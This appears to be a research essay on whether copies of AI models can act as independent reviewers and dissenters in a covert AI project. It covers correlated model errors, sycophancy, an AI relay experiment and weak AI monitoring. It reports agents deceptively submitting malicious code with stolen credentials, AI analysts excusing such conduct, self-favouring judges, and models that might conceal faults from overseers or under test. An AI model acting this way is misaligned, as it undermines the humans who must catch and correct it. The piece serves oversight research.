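The experiments tested only models from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work, so other companies' models may behave differently. The remedies were also meant only to recover the judgement of one agent, so if one agent would miss a sign of misalignment, appointing a copy of it as safety lead might not help. And a safety lead in a covert project would have real authority only as long as the leader allowed it.

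### Why the likeness to human groups may mislead

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their teams with human bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A bystander may fear embarrassment or feel less guilty because others share the blame. The agents' behaviour doesn't show that anything similar happened in them. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and each coder had instructions for only one part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond it can also do harm.

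A further experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give one agent a single part of the program and tell it that the other parts were finished and no other agents were involved. If it still failed to check the whole program, its narrow instructions would be enough to explain the failure. If it checked the program when alone but not when told it had eight colleagues, the presence of others would help explain the failure. Even then, the agent might have learned from human writing that team members leave such checks to someone else, without having a bystander's feelings.

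Some papers apply research on people to AI without making this distinction. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents may conform too much or follow a dominant agent, but they cite research on human groups rather than an experiment on AI agents. Singer and Garzino Demo also compare the early agreement of similar problem-solvers with groupthink, but they argue that variety helps because of the structure of hard problems, whoever is solving them. Their argument is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require AI agents to have human motives. Similarly, a hidden profile can lead any group to the wrong decision if its members don't pool their facts, but fear of losing a job can silence only members who have that fear.

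### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand reviewers

The earlier formula for the chance that a group reports a sign of misalignment assumed that members notice things independently. If a thousand reviewers each independently had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the sign, and reported half of what they noticed, at least one would almost certainly report it. But if the thousand were copies that all noticed the sign or all missed it, the chance of a report could not exceed 5 per cent.

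Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because chance affects a model's answers and each copy may have different information in front of it. Statisticians estimate how many independent reviewers a group is worth with this formula:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 choices between a better and a worse answer. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent reviewers. A thousand reviewers with the same correlation would be worth only 1.8.

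Those models had different developers, so exact copies of one model would probably share more of their errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the judgements of a thousand copies would reduce random error only as much as using 1.1 independent reviewers. Hossain and colleagues caution that this kind of figure does not predict how often the majority will be right.

Kohli (2026) found much the same in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that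 most people didn't choose.

Using different models should therefore help, but it matters which ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two agents with different models and assigned personas outperformed 16 identical agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones helped more, making the group equivalent to 3.8 independent reviewers, up from 1.9. Anybody can download the weaker models, so a covert project could use them without telling an outsider. The three leading models alone still made slightly more accurate majority decisions than the mixed group, so the weaker models would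 be most useful for raising doubts that somebody then investigates.

Copies of an AI model are much more useful when each reads something different. Suppose one of 1,000 long records contains a sign of misalignment. Twelve people who could read five records each would have a 6 per cent chance of opening the right one. A thousand copies could read them all, and if the model recognised 60 per cent of such signs, they would have a 60 per cent chance of finding it. Nine thousand more copies rereading the same records would add little if they missed the sign for the same reason as the first copy. So AI systems could greatly increase how much a small project examines without adding much variety to its judgement.

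### Telling the leader what he thinks

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested agreed with users and flattered them on average, with no significant trend since 2024. But even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not make people's choices more extreme, so an agreeable adviser doesn't always change what its user does.

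A model that gives up a correct answer is more worrying for a safety review. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models did this in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed. The rate may differ for judgements about misalignment. Tests of sycophancy can also give conflicting results. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a set of models on one test and the least on another. The first test mainly measured agreement with factual claims, while the second partly measured whether models sided with users whom other people had judged to be in the wrong. A leader who chose an AI adviser for its good score on one test might therefore still get a sycophantic one.

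AI sycophancy may have a cause like the one in Prendergast's model of yes men. Developers train models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and a person who can't check an answer may prefer one that matches his own opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that users rated sycophantic answers as better. Such ratings could train a model to agree with people even if it has no fear of disagreeing.

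But a leader can hide his opinion from an AI system more easily than from someone who has worked with him for years. He can start a new conversation, describe the evidence neutrally and ask what could be wrong. This would be harder in a covert project if the AI advisers also read the files and messages in which he had made his views clear.

The leader could also keep asking a model until it gave the answer he wanted. If the model rejected a weak safety argument 80 per cent of the time and its answers varied at random, he would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten attempts. This would be harder with an engineer, who would remember having said no. To prevent it, a project could fix the question in advance and record every answer.

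### When an AI speaks for a junior member

AI systems might instead help people to dissent. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. The groups discussed by text whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, so disagreeing with them seemed to put it at risk.

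Every group held one discussion without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, the AI only raised its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinions. The seniors did not know about this relay.

The relay backfired, as juniors felt more marginalised and less safe speaking up, rating their safety at 3.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.3 without AI. They typed about 709 characters, against 578 without AI, but this difference may be due to chance, and they sent no more messages. With the AI that only raised its own counterarguments, juniors felt about as safe as without AI and were more satisfied with the decision. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time, with little sign that either kind of AI changed the decisions.

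Interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments but could not defend them without giving up their anonymity. In effect, the relay made sincere dissent look like devil's advocacy. It protected the junior from punishment, as the incentive view would recommend, but made the group less likely to believe the warning.

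Only 12 juniors used the relay, and none of the options was correct, so the experiment can't show whether AI support would help a group avoid an error. People who rely on AI for their research might also take its objections more seriously than these seniors did. Still, the leader of a covert project shouldn't assume he has heard a worried engineer just because an AI system has passed on her point.

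### Reviewers that may share the fault

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, even outside investigators had to rely on AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people had six days at OpenAI to study the agents' transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

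The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators found no evidence that either analyst had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. They also thought they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

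A covert project would have fewer people to check such work and might have no other model as capable. It isn't clear how often models favour their own work. *K-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three AI judges but markedly less strict with itself, while Grok 4.5 showed almost no such bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) detected no bias when models considered program-verified corrections to their own drafts. A project could therefore reduce the problem by having AI reviewers produce evidence that a person or a simple program can check. Relying on a reviewer's unsupported assurance that a system's aims are harmless would be risky.

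### Trained to be loyal or trained to report

An AI system might still report what frightened employees would not. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes tests in which agents that found evidence of serious harm sometimes contacted the authorities or the media. These agents had no careers to lose, but a leader can retrain or replace an AI system more easily than they can an engineer. The leader of a covert project would also have good reason to train this behaviour away, since a single email could expose the project.

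An AI that was trained for loyalty to a leader and served his interests well would tell him that his system was unsafe, even when he didn't want to hear it, but it might keep the same fault from a board or a regulator. An AI rewarded in training for pleasing him might not even tell him. The closest evidence concerns warmth rather than loyalty. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

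An AI trained to report problems would have different weaknesses. If its training rewarded every report, it would raise many false alarms, and people would learn to ignore them. It would also need a reporting channel that the leader couldn't block, because he could ignore a warning that went only to him.

To find out whether AI reviewers report what people would hide, researchers could plant signs of misalignment in test records and give the records to both engineers and AI systems. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a similar method, planting errors in scientific manuscripts. A manager who controls the engineers' bonuses would tell half of the engineers and half of the AI systems beforehand that he expected the tested system to pass. Afterwards, the researchers would privately ask the engineers what they had noticed. If the manager's opinion reduced the engineers'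 reports but not the AI systems', the AI systems would be supplying dissent that the engineers had withheld out of fear. If it reduced both equally, sycophancy in the AI systems would have suppressed as much dissent as fear did among the engineers.

The researchers could then train three versions of one model, rewarding the first for serving a named leader, the second for reporting faults accurately and the third for neither. Each version could report to the leader and, separately, to an independent board. If the loyal version told the leader as much as the others did but told the board less, its loyalty would have reduced outside scrutiny without hiding faults from him. If it also told the leader less, the loyalty training would have hidden some faults from him too. These results would apply most clearly to ordinary faults, because a model that recognised the experiment could report every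 planted sign of a fault and still conceal a real one.
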